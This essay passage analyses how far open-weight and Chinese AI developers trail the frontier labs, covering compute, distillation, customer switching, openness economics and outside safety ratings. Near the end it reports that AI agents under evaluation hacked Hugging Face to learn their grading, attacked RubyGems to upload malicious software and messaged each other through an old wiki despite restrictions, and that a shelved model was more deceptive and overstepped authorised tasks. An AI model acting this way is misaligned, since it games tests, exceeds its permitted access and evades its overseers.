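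The private results are more useful for judging whether followers could check a leader's work on unfamiliar problems, and they suggest a lag of eight months or more. The public results may be a reasonable guide for a customer who wants help with everyday programming.

The gap can differ greatly between skills. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at designing what users see on a web page, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 far behind in hacking. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

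AISI's estimate of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025. AISI based the estimate on tests of the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and warned that it didn't show whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Results for GLM-5.3 later provided a partial answer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the model performed as well as the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. Since Epoch and AISI use different tests, their figures don't show whether the gap grew between July and October.

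In May, Amodei had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) treated Kimi K3 as a sign of how quickly an American lead could shrink. That was true of coding, but the government tests a few days later suggest that Amodei's estimate for hacking was roughly right.

### The models that outsiders cannot test

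All these figures leave out models that the leaders have built but not released. Epoch AI can score a model only if enough public test results exist, and it notes that leading laboratories sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. For example, its data include an unreleased Google DeepMind system for mathematical research that has no score.

The measured lag depends on which date is used for the leader's model. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April 2026. If a follower had released an equally good model on 7 October, it would have been six months behind counting from the announcement, and almost seven and a half months behind counting from when staff began using it. The lag would have been even shorter counting from the public version's release in June.

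Followers also have models they haven't released, so the gap between a rival's private model and the leader's may be smaller than the published figures. But for the public, and anyone else who has to wait for open weights, the gap is larger than those figures, and nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

The figures are also historical. They show how long ago the leaders had the abilities that open models have now, not how long followers will take to match today's leaders. A follower could take a year to match Fable 5.2 even if the previous gap closed in six months.

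### How followers catch up with less compute

Followers stay fairly close despite having far less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. The essay examines whether followers can make up for a tenfold disadvantage by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' models. Each of these can close the gap only if it helps followers more than it helps leaders.

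Followers probably don't close the gap through their own inventions. Scarce compute does push them to find efficient methods, and DeepSeek has developed several. But developers spend most of their compute on experiments, so a leader with more compute can try more ideas. It can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Many of the largest advances, including modern language models and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

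Copying can be fast even without a full description of the method. In 2021 a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. They knew the outline of its design but not the details, which DeepMind published the same day the academics released their system. On one standard measure, the academics' system scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%.

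Reasoning models spread in a similar way. Several laboratories produced their own within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, although OpenAI had given few details. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. Seeing that something works can be enough to persuade other laboratories to put their best people on it. To the extent this happens, a leader that sells or even announces a model gains little by withholding the paper.

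However, a follower that learned a leader's method on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Leaders also copy followers, which is easy when followers publish. Some people move from leaders to followers, such as from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral, but others move from universities to the richest companies. Epoch therefore doubts that copying and hiring together make up for having a tenth of the compute.

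Distillation is more one-sided, because followers have more to learn from leaders' models than leaders have to learn from followers' models. Epoch AI tentatively concludes from limited evidence that distillation could let a follower reach similar broad abilities with several times less compute, and save even more compute on narrow tasks. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to transfer much of its R1 model's skill to smaller models. R1 scored 80% on a mathematics competition, while a smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 73% and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%.

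Distillation has other limits. A leader can keep its best model to itself, and a follower's model still has to learn by trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in general use. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weakness at hacking supports the American accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. That is possible, since leading companies block many hacking requests, which would leave a distilled model with fewer examples to learn from. But Moonshot may also have spent less effort on hacking.

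Overall, Epoch thinks followers probably can't compete at the frontier with a tenth of the compute. It thinks the Chinese developers are unlikely to narrow the gap much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of making advanced chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The leaders can also use their best AI to speed up their research. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

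### How much credit published research deserves

None of the studies cited here measures what share of the catching up comes from published research. Epoch's estimate for distillation allows a rough calculation, but the result depends heavily on a guess.

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and distillation makes that compute three times as effective. The follower then needs another factor of 3.3 to catch up. Because these gains multiply, we can compare them by their logarithms, and on that measure distillation has closed 48% of the gap. If it makes the compute five times as effective, it has closed 70%. Published papers, leaks, hiring and the follower's own ideas together account for at most the remaining 30% to 52%, because some of the gap may still be open. On these assumptions, published research accounts for less than half of the recent catching up, and perhaps much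 less.

But if distillation multiplies the follower's compute by only 1.5, it covers 18% of the gap, and published research could account for most of the rest. The channels also overlap, since a follower may learn from a paper how to distil a model well, or hire someone who can make a published method work.

How much followers owe to published research also depends on the period. Leaders and followers both use the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Without that paper and many others, most followers might not be able to build a competitive model. Published research therefore deserves much more credit for the existence of followers than for their recent progress against the leaders. Recent progress is more relevant to someone deciding whether to publish a new result today, and the best guess is that published research accounts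 for less than half of it.

### What the leaders still publish and who still releases weights

Papers may contribute less now partly because leading laboratories put less in them. The AI Index found that leading companies withhold training code and dataset sizes, and outside analysts encounter similar gaps. Epoch AI lists the training compute of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as "Unknown" and labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, but it has estimates it considers likely to be right for several Chinese open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* had to infer the size of leading models because the companies don't release details of their design.

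Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *What it takes to compete in AI* was already describing the field as "closed-door research" and linking this to the growing value of the results. That is one person's impression, and none of this evidence includes a count of papers or a measure of how long companies delay them. It shows that leaders disclose less about their best models, but they may still publish a good deal about other work.

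Some companies that once released the weights of their best models have also begun to withhold them. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote an essay in favour of open models. Meta later reportedly discussed abandoning the open release of its largest Llama 4 model, and in April 2026 it released Muse Spark only as a service. According to Epoch AI, Meta apparently plans to offer open versions of its new generation of models "eventually". Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing the weights of most of the others.

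Other companies have become more open. Baidu, which had favoured closed models, released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek's success as a reason. Alibaba's Qwen team has since said its next large model will be open-weight, which Interconnects, a publication about open models, called a big change.

The measured lag of open models depends on whether a few companies keep releasing weights. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all stopped, the best open model might soon be a year behind, even though the three companies would be as close to the leaders as before. Customers could still buy access to their new models, but outsiders could not inspect those models or keep copies.

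### Universities

Universities are much further behind in what they can train themselves. The academics who nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 trained their system on 64 chips for four weeks, which Epoch AI estimates took 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. Its speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 47,000 times as many. The academics' system was specialised for proteins, so a language model makes a fairer comparison. Epoch AI estimates that OLMo 2 13B, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI built with the University of Washington and New York University, took 4.6 × 10²³ operations. The GPT-5 estimate is roughly 140 times as high.

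These figures are for particular projects, and some universities may have access to more. But the leaders' budgets are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, and finds that its compute spending is growing fourfold each year. A university could double its computing budget every year and still fall further behind.

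Academics can get closer to the frontier by working with a company. Epoch lists Tsinghua University and Zhipu as developers of GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6. These partnerships give researchers experience with large models, though the company may decide what they can publish.

Much useful academic work needs far less compute. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, one of the tests that British and American officials used to assess Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model scored higher than GLM-5.2 but never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best models achieved in about half of the 41 tasks. Moonshot's published scores had not shown this gap, and the university didn't need a model of its own to reveal it.

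## Whether a smaller gap limits the leaders' power

Competitors just a few months behind a leader restrain it only if they change what it can do. The most direct evidence comes from customers, because researchers can observe them switching suppliers.

### How quickly customers leave

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to models from almost every major company. Customers can switch models by changing one string of text in their program. Between February 2024 and October 2026, a typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and kept about 4% of that share after a year. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share.

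A leader therefore can't rely on an old model for long. Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that a major developer that stopped releasing models while its rivals continued would lose about 87% of its share within a year. But leading developers keep releasing models, and they keep their positions far better than any one model does. When a new release puts a developer ahead of the other leaders, its lead in capability takes roughly 12 to 17 months to halve, and the extra revenue it gains shows no measurable decline within a year. In spring 2026, only three developers each had more than 5% of paid revenue on OpenRouter.

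Competition rarely makes leaders cut their prices. In January 2025 DeepSeek was selling its V3 and R1 models for roughly a tenth of what established models cost, yet the established models' list prices barely moved. The price of a given level of capability still fell by about 70% a year, because new models offered more for the money. Cheaper rivals and newer models therefore mainly help customers who can switch to them.

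OpenRouter's customers can switch between developers' models unusually easily. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly, and people who use the developers' own apps. The data also cover only models that are on sale. If a leader keeps its best model for its own research, that model has no customers who could switch to a competitor.

### What a lag costs a follower

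Zhang and colleagues measure capability in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely models' abilities vary. At the same price, these customers send about fifteen times as much traffic to a model that is one standard deviation more capable than another. The frontier advances by about one standard deviation a year, so one can estimate how a follower would do if it matched the leader in everything except capability.

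| Follower's lag | Its traffic at the leader's price, compared with the leader's | Price it would have to charge to get equal traffic, compared with the leader's |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 49% | 36–70% |
| 6 months | 24% | 13–49% |
| 12 months | 6% | 2–24% |

The price ranges are wide because Zhang and colleagues could not measure precisely how customers respond to price. Large discounts are still realistic. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies that found open-weight models cost 70–90% less to use than equally capable closed ones. A follower with open weights could therefore win many customers while six months behind, though it would earn much less from each.

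A lag reduces a follower's traffic much more in some kinds of work than in others. By the same calculation, a follower six months behind gets about a fifth as much traffic as the leader in programming and about three quarters as much in trivia, though the trivia estimate is very uncertain. In translation, models more than a year old handle 12% of the work, compared with 0.2% in programming. So a translation agency can find a follower's model a good substitute for the leader's even when a software company would not.

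### How much of the competition comes from open models

Most rivals that take a leader's customers are other companies selling products, and several are leaders themselves. It is harder to tell how much competition open-weight models add.

Meta said in 2024 that people had downloaded its Llama models nearly 350 million times, but a download doesn't show whether anyone used the model. Björkegren cites a better measure from Demirer and colleagues, who found that the market shares of open and closed models rise and fall with their relative prices and capabilities. Their study also uses OpenRouter's figures, so it too covers customers who are unusually ready to switch models. After accounting for capability, price and other features, Zhang and colleagues find no clear sign that these customers prefer open weights, so most of them apparently don't pay extra for the freedom to keep a copy.

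Zhang and colleagues' model can also be used to project what happens as open models catch up. Their theory assumes that every customer can choose an open-weight alternative sold at cost, but they measure its share by adding up free services, models they could not match to test results, and many small models. Together these had 19% of traffic in early 2026. Over the period they studied, the best open-weight model gained 0.36 standard deviations on the frontier. By their formula, a gain of that size makes the alternative about 2.7 times as attractive relative to everything else, which would raise its share from 19% to 39%.

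That 39% is a projection, and the observed share fell instead, averaging 27% up to May 2025 and 15% afterwards. The projection is therefore weak evidence that a smaller gap has already reduced the leaders' market power. The fall doesn't show that open models lost ground, because the group leaves out the well-known open-weight models that companies sell, such as DeepSeek's.

The projection's assumptions imply that if every company with a closed model stopped improving, each would lose about 41% of its share to the open alternative in a year. A company that stopped alone would lose more than twice as much. Open models would keep the leaders from all becoming complacent at once, but the leaders put more pressure on each other than open models do.

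Björkegren looked instead at the bond market. Long-term interest rates partly reflect what investors expect of the economy, so a model release that changes those expectations might move rates. He examined 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open. The yield on long-term American government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points in the weeks around a typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around a typical open one.

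The difference did not depend on how capable the model was, how far it trailed the frontier or whether a Chinese company made it. Investors may therefore expect open models to distribute the gains from AI differently. But they may also expect more companies to borrow money to build their own systems, or the release dates may have coincided with other news. In some tests, the rise around open releases was also hard to distinguish from the general trend. The study is a reason to think openness matters economically, but it doesn't measure any company's power.

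### Bostrom on shared algorithms and unequal compute

Customers can restrain a leading developer only while it needs them. Sharing research openly might limit leaders' power for longer if it enabled many developers to build advanced AI themselves. But even if developers shared the same algorithms, those with the most compute and data would build the best systems.

Bostrom, who makes this point, doesn't regard it as simply a disadvantage. People can buy compute, governments can control it to some extent, and many countries have some. Power over advanced AI would then roughly follow existing wealth and political power. With secret algorithms, that power might go to one laboratory that happened to make a crucial discovery. Bostrom thinks a small group is more likely to make such a discovery than to acquire most of the world's compute. Openness would therefore make an unknown group less likely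 to gain power unexpectedly and leave existing governments and elites in a stronger position.

He also describes a case in which openness would help a small group. Suppose the world already has more than enough hardware for superintelligent AI and lacks only one idea. If all research were secret, each group would have to make every discovery itself, which would strongly favour large groups. If research were open, everyone would start from shared knowledge, and a small group could win by contributing the last idea.

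The effect could be large. Suppose one company has 1,000 researchers and a hundred small groups have ten each. If a team has to discover everything itself, its chance of winning might be proportional to the square of its size, and the small groups together would have a 1% chance. If only one idea is missing, the chance might be proportional to size, and they would have a 50% chance.

The essayist Scott Alexander has changed his mind about openness, partly because AI did not develop as he had expected. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written in August 2026, he recalls objecting to OpenAI's original plan to be open. He and others did not yet understand how much compute and training would matter. They imagined advanced AI as an algorithm that could leak and allow anyone who had it to become a frontier laboratory. Alexander now finds openness less frightening because people with an open-weight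 model can use it but not improve on it.

This is a little too strong, since outsiders often adapt open models and sometimes make them better at particular tasks. But very few of them could train a successor that competes with the leaders' next models. If Alexander is right, open weights are less dangerous than he once feared, but they are also a weaker check on the leaders, because they give people some independence from the companies without the means to compete.

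### Why better algorithms don't close the gap

An algorithm that everyone can use may still leave the leaders as far ahead as before. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained why in 2023 by distinguishing two effects of greater efficiency. The *access effect* lets more developers afford to reach a given level of capability. The *performance effect* lets every developer, including the leaders, reach a higher level with the compute it already has.

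Suppose a leader has 1,000 units of compute, a follower has 100, and a model that can design drugs takes 1,000 to build. Someone then publishes a method that makes all compute ten times as effective. The follower can now build the drug-designing model, which is the access effect. But the leader can now build a model that would previously have needed 10,000 units, and that model may have abilities nobody has seen before. The leader still has ten times as much effective compute as the follower.

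This example assumes that the method helps both developers equally, but Gundlach and colleagues found that many improvements do not. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), they estimate that better algorithms made training tens of thousands of times more efficient for developers whose training compute kept growing with the frontier. They estimate that smaller developers gained far less, closer to what they gained from better hardware.

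This can happen, for instance, when a new method makes capability rise more steeply with compute. Suppose a tenfold advantage in compute under the new method is worth as much as about an eighteenfold advantage under the old one. GPT-5's estimated 140-fold advantage in training compute over the academic model OLMo 2 13B would then be worth as much as a 480-fold advantage under the old method, so the gap would grow even if both developers had read the same paper.

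Gundlach and colleagues also point out that such a method may look unimpressive in a small experiment. A university could discover one and have no reason to think it important, while a company that tested it at scale would see its value.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts this evidence but suggests another explanation. Algorithms may favour large developers because developers were increasing their compute and looked for methods that would work at the scale they expected to reach. Researchers might find more methods that suit smaller budgets if they concentrated on looking for them. Epoch AI's observation that scarce compute has pushed DeepSeek to find efficient methods fits this explanation. The explanation gives universities and public funders a reason to work on problems that the largest companies neglect, although nobody knows how much progress is possible on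 those problems.

In his December 2026 account of Anthropic's progress, Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and outsiders have usually overestimated the figure. If secret methods account for much of Anthropic's lead, publishing them could help a follower that can afford training runs of that size.

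But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find and test new methods. A follower that received all of Anthropic's current methods would catch up, but to stay level it would have to keep receiving new ones or have enough compute to discover its own.

### Whether diminishing returns will let followers catch up

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue that compute will matter less over time, because each further increase improves a model less than the last. If returns diminish quickly enough, "meek" models, which developers train on small budgets, should eventually perform almost as well as the leaders' models, even if the leaders' budgets grow much faster.

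The argument concerns how accurately a model predicts text. A model's avoidable error is roughly proportional to *C*^−α, where *C* is its compute and α is a small positive number. Suppose α is 0.15, the follower's avoidable error is 1, and the leader has ten times the follower's compute. The leader's error is then about 0.71, and the gap is 0.29. If the follower's effective compute grows a thousandfold and the leader now has a hundred times as much as the follower, their errors fall to about 0.35 and 0.18. The gap in accuracy shrinks to about 0.18, even though the leader's compute advantage has grown from tenfold to a hundredfold.

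The argument relies on followers benefiting from progress made elsewhere. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which uses the same framework, acknowledges that leading companies may keep their best methods and data to themselves, which could greatly slow followers' progress. It argues that followers still catch up in the long run if some progress is shared, even when new methods help large developers more. Published research therefore matters to this argument even if it contributes little to followers' recent gains.

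However, a small difference in error can make a large difference in what a model can do. Suppose an AI agent has to complete 1,000 steps without a mistake. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it finishes about 37% of its tasks. At 99.8%, it finishes about 14%. The two agents would score nearly the same on a test of single steps, but an employer would much prefer the first. OpenRouter's customers behave as though such differences matter, at least in programming.

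Followers may also catch up too late. A leader needs a decisive advantage only long enough to entrench itself, and followers who would have caught up ten years later can't undo that. The case for eventual convergence is plausible, but it is more reassuring about AI prices than about whether someone could use a temporary lead to seize power.

### When AI speeds up the leader's own research

When the frontier advanced about 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a follower four months behind trailed by 4.7 points. If that pace doubles and the follower stays four months behind, the gap grows to 9.3 points.

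The follower may not stay four months behind. The outcome depends on how quickly its own research speeds up.

| What the follower does after the leader's pace doubles | Gap after one year, in points | Lag after one year, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles its pace at the same time | 4.7 | 2 |
| Repeats the leader's progress four months later | 9.3 | 4 |
| Continues at its old pace | 18.7 | 8 |

In November 2026 METR published evidence that something like this doubling had happened at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the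 true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Those speedups would give a gap of 6 or 14 points in the second row of the table.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't fully check how METR settled on a figure of about two.

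METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute has not grown fast enough to explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably contributed more in late 2025. This matters to followers because a company whose models speed up its research can use the resulting models to speed it up again. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

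In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' speed. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently its algorithms use that compute. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, all of the acceleration has to come from faster progress in algorithms. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size and causes of the acceleration are uncertain. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

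Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute are equally important, so progress depends on the square root of each. In this model, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast with the same compute. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up, of about twelve times. Both figures are very uncertain, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

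If someone leaked the leader's best AI to a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, the follower would match the leader's capability that day, but Cotra's model also suggests that it would then start to fall behind again. Even if the follower could somehow do as much research work as the leader, it would have only a tenth of the compute for experiments, so it would improve its algorithms about 32% as fast. But AI researchers need compute to run too. If the follower could run only a tenth as many of them, it would improve its algorithms only 10% as fast.

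Followers can also use AI to speed up their research, with models they buy, download or build. But they don't have the leaders' unreleased models, and a leader can restrict what its public models will do for competitors, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. METR studied only Anthropic, so its estimate doesn't show whether followers are accelerating at the same rate. Being close behind may remain a useful check if they are, but otherwise a lag that is harmless today could become a decisive disadvantage within a year or two.

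### How openness can help large companies

The largest companies may also gain from openness. In 2023 David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that making AI open does not by itself spread power, because a few companies control the compute, the data and much of the software that developers need. A small firm can download a model for free and still depend on a large company to run it.

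Widder, Whittaker and West also argue that large companies benefit when outsiders use their free software. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, two popular sets of tools for building AI models. The companies can then more easily hire developers who have learned these tools and add what those developers build with them to their own products. The three researchers also think companies use the language of openness to discourage regulation.

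Bostrom's explanation of why a firm might give away its ideas supports part of this critique. A firm can profit from a free idea if it owns something that the idea makes more valuable. His example is a mining company that discovers how to extract ore it previously couldn't reach. The company profits from its own deposits even if competitors copy the technique. In AI, chips and data centres are like those deposits, which helps explain why companies that sell them support open weights.

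When a developer releases a model's weights, other firms can run the same model and charge less than the developer does. Among the models Zhang and colleagues could compare, the developer typically charged nearly four times as much as the cheapest outside host. Open weights can therefore reduce the power of a company that sells models while increasing demand for the chips and data centres that other large companies own.

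Rapid competition also favours companies that can afford to lose money. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a frontier model costing $100 million to $1 billion to train must be earning roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion a year within a month of its launch to recover that cost, because customers soon leave for newer models. A large developer can spread its costs over many models and use what it learns from one in the next. A small company may be unable to build a second model if its first sells badly.

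Companies that give their weights away have even less revenue to cover the cost. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) contends that open-weight models almost certainly don't pay for themselves. It attributes their release to unusual circumstances: investors are spending heavily on AI, open releases bring prestige, regulation is light, and every other developer is behind OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has less to lose by giving its model away.

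The essay's author doubts that a Chinese company would still release its weights if its models overtook Claude and GPT. Meta and Alibaba have already kept some of their best models closed, although neither was clearly ahead. A trailing company can help restrain the leaders by releasing its weights, but it has more reason to withhold them as it catches up.

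## How careful the recipients are and what harm they could do

Most developers that release the weights of powerful models trail the leading developers, and critics of openness suspect they are less careful. Outside ratings mostly support that suspicion, but the leaders also rate poorly, and the most prominent accident of 2026 began inside one of OpenAI's tests. Harm from open models is harder to establish. Several groups have shown that GLM-5.3 could help someone break into computers, but more than a month after its release nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to it.

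### How outsiders rate the developers

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. The index uses the American university grading scale, on which an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

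| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
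| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The three leaders scored far higher than the rest. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, the four companies best known for open weights, averaged 0.64. But xAI, an American company, scored almost exactly the same, and the three companies that failed come from three different continents. In the last column, which grades whether a company has a credible plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, six of the nine failed and none did better than a D+.

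Some of the difference reflects how much companies disclose. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of those ten is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. Five companies answered it, and they took the first five places. A company that tested its models thoroughly and told nobody would get a low grade. That is partly fair, since secret tests can't reassure anyone outside the company, but a low grade doesn't prove that a company is careless.

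The grades also go out of date. In June the institute found no published safety framework at Z.ai and thought the company's grade mostly reflected Chinese regulation. Z.ai has since written a framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI.

A safety framework is a set of promises by a company to add certain protections to a model, or hold it back, if tests show that it has certain dangerous abilities. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) notes that such policies became common after a May 2024 summit in Seoul and that it is unclear whether companies would keep to them under pressure.

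According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some said their conduct would depend on competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. This retreat doesn't make the four companies less careful than Mistral, which never made such pledges prominently enough to retreat from them, but it does make their present caution a poor guide to what they will do next year.

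### Testing a model before anyone can download it

Tests before release matter most for open weights, because the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025, to run more of these tests. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and then measured how dangerous it became. This is the right test for an open model because somebody is bound to try the same thing later, and hundreds of versions without safeguards did appear after the release.

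In Zhang's summary of the biology results, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The top models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI accepted that releasing gpt-oss could add something to what people could do in biology, but judged that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing models and released it.

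That judgement depended on what other companies had already released. Without R1 and Kimi K2, gpt-oss would have been a bigger advance over the available models, and OpenAI might have had to withhold it. So one developer's release makes it easier for the next developer, even a careful one, to justify its own. Özcan and colleagues call the standard a moving target and object that OpenAI applied it without any outside oversight.

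Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, though they may have tested the models privately. They had a good Chinese example of published evaluations to follow. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had released *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which assesses models for seven kinds of danger, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It sets "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" for early warnings.

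David Krueger, one of the experts who graded the nine companies, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger but can't establish safety. Zhang proposes that developers state beforehand which attackers they have in mind, by technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. A test of whether a model helps a lone amateur doesn't show how much it would help a well-funded group, and it is often unclear from published results which of the two the testers meant.

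The index doesn't cover universities. Few of them could train a model near the frontier, so a careless university would mostly do harm through what it published. For example, research on how easily someone can retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests both warns developers and informs attackers. Universities also supply many of the tests that reveal other people's carelessness, such as Carnegie Mellon's ExploitBench.

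### The leaders' lapses and restraint

In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's own AI agents got access to the internet while under evaluation and hacked Hugging Face to find out how the test was grading them, as Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) recount in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. Other OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a software repository, to try to upload malicious software. Some used an old wiki to send each other messages despite restrictions on doing so.

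In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames these incidents on faulty test environments and thinks that cybersecurity standards several years old would have prevented them, though many AI safety researchers regard them as a crisis for alignment. Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta, similarly describes a "grad student lab" security culture at the companies, among people working sixty hours a week to ship products, in his interview for ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*.

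Neither explanation is flattering to the leaders, which had the money and staff to secure their tests. A leader also tests more capable models, so it needs to be more careful than a follower to be equally safe.

After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI responded by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October. It reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

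During the same pause, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Giving up a planned product costs money, so it is better evidence of caution than a published framework.

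The nearest equivalent among the followers is Z.ai's decision to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for a time in August. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Concordia later wrote a framework with Z.ai, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the delay itself is documented.

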